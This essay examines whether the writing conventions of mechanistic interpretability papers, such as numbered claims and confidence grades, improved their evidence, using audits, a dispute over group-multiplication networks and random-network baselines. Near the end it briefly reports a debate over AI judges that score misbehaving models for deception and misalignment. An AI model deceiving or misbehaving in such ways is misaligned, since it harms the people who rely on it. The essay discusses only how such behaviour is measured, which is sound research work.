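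The rules also make the influence of the circuits papers harder to measure. EMNLP 2023 required a limitations section, so its presence in an interpretability paper from that conference is not evidence of Distill's influence. A better test would compare interpretability papers with other papers from the same conference, counting the limitations sections that go beyond the requirement, for example by reporting how often a method failed.

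NeurIPS also listed "Negative Results" as a contribution type authors could choose for 2026. The result must contradict a widely held belief, change how researchers approach an important question, and include analysis that goes beyond reporting that an experiment failed. A small, partly unexplained failure such as Anthropic's tanh penalty would probably not qualify, so the new category doesn't replace informal notes.

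### People and forums

For several years, few interpretability researchers published at conferences, so they mostly didn't learn these habits from conference rules. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models with similar methods. One developed within NLP and had its own popular workshop by 2018. The other formed around the circuits papers and attracted people worried about the dangers of AI, many of them from outside NLP or outside machine learning entirely.

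Until the middle of 2023, people in the second community mostly shared their research on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many newcomers to interpretability came through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research that began in 2021. A newcomer who learned the field from forum posts would have thought it normal to publish short, tentative and unfinished reports.

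The habit of hedging results did not come only from Distill. Someone who posted a hedged result on the Alignment Forum in 2022 might have been imitating *Zoom In* or following LessWrong, where users were already complaining in 2018 about how others used epistemic statuses. The post would look the same either way. Open Philanthropy, which had published Muehlhauser's advice, also funded mechanistic interpretability research, so the same people could easily have encountered both traditions.

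The two communities noticed differences in culture as much as in methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in 2022 Nanda described mechanistic interpretability as a field that "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected that the main difference was "the authors' social network". Others in NLP complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results. One problem was that the two groups published in different places, so many NLP researchers didn't know the forum discussions existed and many newcomers didn't read the NLP papers.

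Nanda's career shows how a writing habit can move between organisations. He worked with Olah at Anthropic and helped write the induction-heads paper. When he discussed that work on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he was making teaching materials for the field and was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team for language models. That team later published progress updates that serve much the same purpose as *Circuits Updates*.

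Some newer projects let anyone contribute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes ARBOR, in which researchers post questions about reasoning models, look for collaborators and share partial results. Lan and colleagues also propose a site, which they describe as a kind of extended LessWrong, for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. People could comment or revise there at any time.

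Lan and colleagues' proposal resembles the printed comments in the induction-heads paper, but it would remove one weakness of those comments because authors wouldn't choose who responds. They admit that the site would be much less useful without active users, and useful criticism already gets lost in chat servers and private messages.

As interpretability researchers began to submit to conferences, some of the conventions fitted better than others. The 2026 NeurIPS rules allow nine pages of main text in a fixed template and require anonymous submission. A numbered claim or a confidence grade fits easily because it takes up only a line. Signed comments from outsiders who have corresponded with the authors are hard to include in an anonymous submission, and a change log has little purpose in an unpublished paper.

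### Nanda's advice on writing papers

Nanda has since supervised more than twenty papers and written a guide for people writing their own. He thinks a paper should make one to three specific claims, and everything else in it should support them. He reasons that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so the author should choose which ones rather than leave it to chance.

He also recommends ending the introduction with the traditional list of contributions, but written as claims the authors believe to be true. Each claim can come with a brief pointer to its supporting evidence. The result is close to a list of numbered claims.

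Nanda's advice on confidence differs from both of the main circuits examples. Olah and colleagues made strong claims that might be false, and Olsson and colleagues graded theirs, but Nanda tells authors to reword a claim until it matches the evidence. "X is always true" makes for a more interesting paper than "X is sometimes true", but it needs far better support.

An advantage of his approach is that a modest claim stays modest when other people cite it, whereas they often leave out a claim's grade, as happened with the induction-heads paper. The drawback is that a cautious author may never state a bold hypothesis that someone else would have tested. The induction-heads team's boldest claim, for instance, prompted several good experiments.

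Nanda acknowledges that building a paper around a few claims tempts authors to ignore results that don't fit. He tells them to spend a lot of time looking for flaws in their own argument and, where possible, to repeat the most important experiments with a different method. For exploratory work, he advises them to be sceptical of any result with a p-value above 0.001 (a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). The usual threshold in many fields is 0.05, but a researcher who tests a hundred wrong ideas should expect about five of them to pass it.

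He thinks better of papers that admit their limitations early, though he isn't sure whether this makes conference acceptance more or less likely. He also values replications and negative results more than he thinks most reviewers do. He therefore advises the people he supervises to do the best science they can for most of a project, then adapt the paper to reviewers' tastes near the end. If this makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo the changes before posting it publicly.

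## Whether the conventions raised the standard of evidence

A way of writing can spread through a field without improving anyone's evidence. The best case that the circuits conventions did improve it has four premises:

1. The conventions separate a paper's claims and show what supports each one.
2. Claims presented in this way are easier to test.
3. Other researchers do test them.
4. When a claim fails, researchers change what they say afterwards.

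If all four hold, authors learn that somebody will probably catch a weak claim, so they gather better evidence before making a claim. The argument fails if any one of the four doesn't hold. For example, researchers who test claims diligently but keep citing the ones that failed haven't raised their standard of evidence.

### What a clearly labelled result leaves out

Suppose the stripe team switches off neuron 212, finds that the network gets worse at recognising zebras, and prints the result under Claim 1. Readers can see the evidence for the claim, but not why the drop should mean that the network recognises zebras by using this neuron to detect stripes. Switching off the neuron might instead have disrupted later neurons by giving them inputs they never normally receive. The team has to assume that this didn't happen, and the size of the drop doesn't test the assumption. Economists call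 this an identification assumption, and they expect anyone who claims to have found a cause to state the ones they rely on.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether interpretability researchers state their assumptions. They picked ten papers from 2023 and 2024, covering four families of methods. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and the other four didn't state any. In eight of the ten, the researchers fully or partly treated a good score on some measure as proof of a cause. The other two papers were about how such scores can mislead.

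Two of the ten papers, the 2023 paper on features in a one-layer language model and its 2024 successor on Claude 3 Sonnet, came from the Transformer Circuits Thread. Lin and Liu gave both the worst possible rating for stating assumptions, for testing them, and for treating a score as proof. In this small sample, papers from the series that popularised the conventions showed poorly what their causal claims depend on.

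The audit has its own weaknesses. One person rated all ten papers. Lin and Liu describe the 2023 paper as a study of GPT-2, which makes their reading of the details harder to trust. Authors can also state their assumptions without giving them a separate section.

A larger version covered 30 papers, which two people rated separately. Lin and Liu report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But the raters saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so the count would probably have been zero whatever the main texts contained.

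The two raters also agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions, when chance would have produced about 42%. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that researchers state their assumptions unclearly, but the rating rules may have been unclear instead. They counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as treating a score as proof of a cause, depending on how they settled disagreements between the raters. They don't offer these figures as estimates for the whole field.

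The distinction is sound, even though the numbers are uncertain. Readers can tell from a label such as "Strong, Causal" that somebody ran an ablation, but not what must be true for the ablation to support the claim.

### Two explanations of the same network

There is better evidence that claims are easier to test when a paper shows the support for them. In the clearest case, a dispute over some very small networks, one team numbered its evidence and another answered it point by point.

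Five numbered cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. These rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. In the experiment, a network with one layer of 128 neurons receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that combines them. After enough training, it is right almost every time.

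*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the network combines rearrangements by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In the simplest version, each matrix is a single number, −1 for a rearrangement that takes an odd number of swaps and +1 for one that takes an even number. Two odd rearrangements then give −1 × −1 = +1, so the answer must be even, which rules out half of the 120 possibilities. Four-by-four matrices can identify the answer exactly.

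The team gave four numbered lines of evidence:

1. Output: two sets of matrices, the single numbers and one four-by-four set, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores that the network gave to possible answers.
2. Lookup tables: the weights that take in the two rearrangements consisted almost entirely of entries from those matrices.
3. Multiplication: the researchers could recover the product of the two matrices from the neurons' activations.
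4. Ablation: deleting the parts of the network that the explanation relied on ruined its performance, while deleting what the explanation treated as noise did no harm and often helped.

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the network sorts rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move card 1 to place 5.

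In slightly simplified form, a neuron can test for this set by adding two numbers. The first depends on where the first rearrangement puts card 1: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The second depends on which place's card the second rearrangement moves to place 5: −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. If card 1 goes to place 2, and the card in place 2 then goes to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The total is zero only when card 1 ends in place 5, so the neuron fires only when card 1 is somewhere else. The neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. With 25 such tests, one for each card and place, the network can work out the answer.

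Because the evidence was numbered, Stander and colleagues could respond to each of the four pieces specifically. They agreed that the output scores matched the matrices, but proved that counting shared sets would produce the same match. They also agreed that the network needed the weights in question, which both explanations predict. They found no sign of the lookup tables or the multiplication, except in the simple case of −1 and +1.

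The researchers also reported results that the matrix explanation didn't predict. For example, the numbers each neuron adds together took only a few distinct values. The network's loss also fell when the researchers changed its neurons to output the absolute value of a negative total instead of zero, which makes each neuron a better test for its set.

The four lines of evidence were less separate than they appeared. A neuron that sorts rearrangements into sets produces activations mathematically similar to entries from the matrices, so several of the measurements would have supported either explanation. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, accepted the first paper in 2023 and its rival in 2024. Peer reviewers can check whether the evidence fits the explanation a paper proposes, but they would have had to think of the rival explanation themselves to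 notice that the evidence fitted it too.

### How a third team reconciled them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that both teams had missed. In a simpler case, three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every rearrangement of the cards is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a matrix can describe. With five cards, the network often uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

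The matrices are therefore present in the network, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. But each point can land in only five places, so the numbers reaching a neuron take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had seen. Wu and colleagues proved that these numbers have the new structure if and only if they have both old properties.

The new explanation also solved a puzzle in the first paper, where Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the set learned more often needs five points and at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

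To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose the right answer beats every other answer by at least 5 points in the idealised network, and the real network's lead can differ from that by at most 3 points. The real network must then be right too. If the lead could differ by 6 points, the proof couldn't guarantee that the real network is right.

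The team trained 100 networks. Testing each one on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements took 2.2 seconds on average, and every network got every pair right. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When the team inspected these networks, it found that many did deviate from the explanation. A proof based only on the sets guaranteed nothing for any network.

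The dispute is only partly settled. Wu and colleagues claim to understand about half of their networks. They warn that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the people who translated the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic, and they wrote the proof for the rival explanation themselves. But when they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the sets couldn't explain, the results pointed in the same direction as before. Those interventions could have shown that an explanation was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence that it was right.

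Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs auditing, and they blame it on inconsistent methods. That seems slightly wrong, because the second team deliberately copied the first team's setup. Both teams found real patterns in individual neurons, then claimed to know the whole algorithm without showing exactly how the neurons combine.

The numbered evidence made the first paper easier to challenge, and the first team seems to have welcomed the challenge. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. But the first team still claimed too much, even though it listed its evidence. Stander and colleagues also claimed too much when they announced that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network, even though they wrote in the same paper that researchers should treat proposed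 mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly.

### Who tests claims, and what happens when they fail

Researchers have tested several other claims from circuits-style papers, including universality, the role of induction heads, and the crosscoder's three groups of features. But these are some of the field's best-known claims, and people would probably have tested them however they were presented. Nobody knows how many numbered claims in less famous papers remain untested.

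Lan and colleagues think researchers have little reason to check one part of somebody else's paper, because doing so takes time and money, brings little prestige, and competes with deadlines for new papers. The results of such checks can also be hard to find. For example, a researcher applied a stricter test to the well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, much less than the published measure of its quality had suggested. The researcher, who was unsure how to interpret the numbers, reported this in a comment, so anyone who reads only the original paper will miss it.

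The evidence is mixed on what happens after a failed test. Anthropic's team added notices to its notes on ghost grads, and users of crosscoders moved to an improved version. But some people still cite the induction-heads paper without mentioning that its strongest evidence came from small models.

The larger audit by Lin and Liu hints that a method's known failures can change how the researchers who use it write. Several papers have shown how activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes, can mislead. In one case, as Lin and Liu describe it, adjusting what looked like the right direction produced the expected behaviour, but so did adjusting a direction perpendicular to it. Under the stricter rule for settling raters' disagreements, only two of seven papers on activation patching treated a good score as proof of a cause, compared with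 all six papers on sparse autoencoders.

Lin and Liu think the published failures partly protected research on activation patching from the same mistake. That would be good evidence that failed tests change later claims, but the samples are tiny and the ratings came from abstracts. Some of the seven papers may also be the critiques themselves, which would naturally rate well.

### The case that the conventions mainly help readers

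On the rival view, the conventions mostly make papers easier to read, and can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

Stating confidence and limitations can make readers trust a claim more without improving the evidence for it. Suppose two teams each have the same twenty photographs of stripes, and both write that neuron 212 detects stripes. The second team also adds "confidence: medium", lists three limitations, including that nobody tested drawings, and ends with an open question. Many readers will trust the second team more, with some reason, since a team that names three flaws has probably looked for others and may have fixed some. But readers who are impressed by the admission may forget that somebody still has to test drawings.

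The grades in the induction-heads paper partly fit this view, because the paper never defined "medium". But purely decorative grades shouldn't predict anything, and later work did the most to undermine the claim with the weakest grade. This is only one paper, but it suggests that honest grades can contain information about the evidence.

The view that the conventions did not raise the standard of evidence is harder to dismiss for the field as a whole. When authors state their confidence, readers can see where the evidence is weak, but authors can keep publishing with the same level of evidence if nobody requires anything better.

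### A defence of qualitative evidence

In the argument so far, better evidence has mostly meant more tests and more measurement. Olah and Jermyn think this is often the wrong aim for a young field.

Olah and Jermyn argue that any single number hides most of the data behind it. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same averages, spreads and correlations but look completely different on a graph. Mature sciences can rely on summary numbers because people already understand what they mean and how they go wrong. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn often see researchers invent a measure, claim that it corresponds to something interesting, and then measure it very carefully. They compare this to cargo-cult science because it looks rigorous even though nobody has shown that the measure tracks the thing of interest. They count their own team's early enthusiasm for the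 tanh penalty as an example.

They also argue that numbers are most useful for choosing between a few known explanations. A physicist can design an experiment to separate general relativity from one particular rival because the two theories' predictions differ in known ways. But a physicist in the 1800s comparing explanations for the Sun's energy would have had only wrong ones to choose from, since nobody knew about nuclear physics. Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, and they are more likely to think of a new explanation by looking closely at messy data than by looking at a score.

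Olah and Jermyn suspect that numbers are popular partly for practical reasons. Every field uses line plots, which need a single number for each point, whereas displaying thousands of features requires custom software. Numbers are also easy to defend, because presenting data in a standard format looks scientific even if the work is weak.

The dispute over group operations supports much of this. The figure of 84.8% was precise, but it fit both explanations. Stander and colleagues found their explanation only after examining the numbers reaching individual neurons, when a graph of one neuron's values showed a few sharp clusters. Measurement was still essential later. Wu and colleagues tried to prove a number, and their failures showed them how many networks they didn't understand.

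To tell whether a qualitative finding is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern too detailed to be noise that can't have come from the measuring instrument or any other source, so it must reflect something in the object itself. Robert Hooke didn't need a statistical test when he saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, because a flaw in the lens could have blurred or distorted the image but couldn't have produced rows of compartments. Olah and Jermyn make the same argument about the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, saying that people could disagree about how to interpret the weights but that the weights clearly have real structure.

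They add that a signal this strong survives cherry-picking. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of boring things and never mentioned them. This argument works for showing that something exists, but not for showing how common it is. One good picture of cells proves that some living things contain them, but not that all living things consist of them. *Zoom In*'s claim that features are typically meaningful is also a claim about how common something is.

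A striking pattern can also be real and still mislead people about how something works. The first two teams in the dispute over group operations both found clear structure, but their explanations were incomplete. Researchers made a similar point by using standard neuroscience methods to study the 6502, a microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. The methods included ablation and tuning curves, which were also used on the curve neurons. They produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

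### Saliency maps and random networks

Olah and Jermyn themselves raise a harder case, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. For a photograph of a bird, the map may show a crisp outline of the bird. The outline is far too detailed to be noise, but the photograph already contained it. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that some of these maps mostly reflect the image, so researchers can't use the signal of structure to show that the maps reveal anything about the network. They need some other argument or experiment.

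One such experiment is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the outline is still there, it probably came from the photograph. Lan and colleagues include this kind of check in their example guidelines, advising researchers to run their method on random networks and verify that the results get worse. They cite a 2018 study of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues.

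Autoencoders for language models have a similar problem, because the text that goes into a model is also full of structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison tried autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automatic scores for how easy the autoencoders' features are to interpret did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

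One likely reason is that even a random network responds similarly to the same word in different sentences. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that fires reliably on "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing about days. Someone who looked at that feature would see a clear pattern and might credit the network with a concept that was only in the text.

The result supports one half of the defence, Olah and Jermyn's warning that a popular measure can fail to track what researchers care about. It weakens the other half, because a list of examples for a feature may be tidy for some reason other than structure, so by their own definition the tidiness isn't a signal of structure. The features of trained networks could still be meaningful, and researchers can still test whether changing a feature has the effect they expect.

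Findings from weights are much safer. If the grid of weights between two curve neurons shows an arc, the arc can't have come from an input image, and random weights almost never form one by chance. So the signal of structure works well for Olah and Jermyn's example from the original Circuits articles, but much less well for features that researchers find by running text through a model.

It isn't clear how new the test was. Lan and colleagues cite a post from the discussion that followed, in which Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, wrote that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". If he meant the comparison with random networks, the earlier attempts hadn't made it a routine check. It may be becoming routine, as a year later Korznikov and colleagues cited the paper and devoted their own to comparing autoencoders with random baselines.

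### Whether required checks would help

One response to these problems is to require more from authors. Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their checklists. Authors would have to:

- say in the abstract whether they are claiming to have found a cause;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- number their assumptions in a separate section, with reasons for believing each one;
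- for each main assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a finding that would count against it;
- discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The stripe team might write: "Assumption 1: switching off neuron 212 doesn't give later neurons inputs they never normally receive. We also set the neuron to its average activation instead of zero. If the effect on zebras had disappeared, we would have withdrawn Claim 1." This extends the circuits conventions to a part of the argument they usually leave out.

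Lan and colleagues would rather let standards develop through continuous review on their proposed site for replications and criticisms. Readers could click on a claim there to see which experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on, down to a particular graph. If a claim about neuron 212 relied on an earlier neuron being an edge detector, and somebody showed that the earlier neuron wasn't one, the site would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone who follows it. This would address the problem of people continuing to cite failed claims, but somebody would have to record these dependencies and keep them up to date.

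Lin and Liu accept that authors may fill a required section with boilerplate, and say reviewers will need guidance on telling real assumptions from perfunctory ones. Lan and colleagues similarly warn that a study that passes a checklist can seem more rigorous than it is, and want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

Researchers in a neighbouring area argued about this online in 2026, after one group proposed stricter checks for studies of deception and other bad behaviour in AI models. The group had scored the same set of answers from misbehaving models with several versions of an AI judge, a language model that grades answers. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the version.

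The researcher who developed the original judge replied that he had read about 500 of the answers it flagged and thought it worked well. He said that testing many judges and comparing them with human ratings would have delayed the paper and added almost nothing. He feared that such requirements would lead to "performative" science, in which authors add four pages about judges to an appendix because people expect it. Peer reviewers had already complained that his judge lacked a comparison with human ratings, without suggesting what might be wrong with it.

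Another researcher answered that the checks would have been very useful to other people. His own project teams had spent days looking for bugs in their code when a difference in results came from a slightly different instruction to the judge. He also described a later paper that had used too few test questions, which nearly doubled some of its measured rates of misalignment. A routine requirement for more questions would have greatly reduced the error. The first researcher conceded that the checks would have helped follow-up work, but said that authors can't predict which papers others will build on.

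Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about who should do the work, since authors run the checks but most of the benefit goes to people who later build on the paper. A requirement makes the most sense for checks that take little work and catch known mistakes, such as running an interpretability method on a random network. Requiring authors to name a result that would have made them withdraw the claim also makes boilerplate harder to use, because readers can see whether the answer is specific.

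### Comparing papers before and after

The most direct way to find out whether the conventions raised the standard of evidence would be to compare papers from before and after they spread. The audit by Lin and Liu doesn't allow that comparison because its ten main papers all date from 2023 and 2024. It also doesn't compare papers that use the conventions with papers that don't.

A proper comparison would need random samples of papers from before and after 2020, and raters to read them in full. Someone would first have to remove the dates, names, claim numbers and confidence grades, so that the raters judged the evidence and not its presentation. For each main claim, the raters could record how many kinds of test the paper used, whether it included a random baseline, and whether outsiders later reproduced the result.

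The study would also need a comparison group, because machine learning changed in many other ways over the same period. Suppose the share of claims with a random baseline rose from 10% to 40% in circuits-style papers and from 10% to 35% in other interpretability papers. The conventions would then explain at most about 5 percentage points of the 30-point rise in circuits-style papers, and perhaps none, since careful researchers may be more likely to adopt them. Suitable papers from before 2020 would also be scarce, because mechanistic interpretability was so small then.

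An experiment on readers would be easier. Researchers could write two versions of a paper with the same three deliberate errors in its evidence, one with numbered claims and grades and one in ordinary prose. They would give each version to 50 interpretability researchers and ask them to find problems and say how much they trusted the main claim. If readers of the numbered version found more of the errors, that would support the idea that the conventions make claims easier to test. If they found no more errors but trusted the paper more, that would support the rival view.
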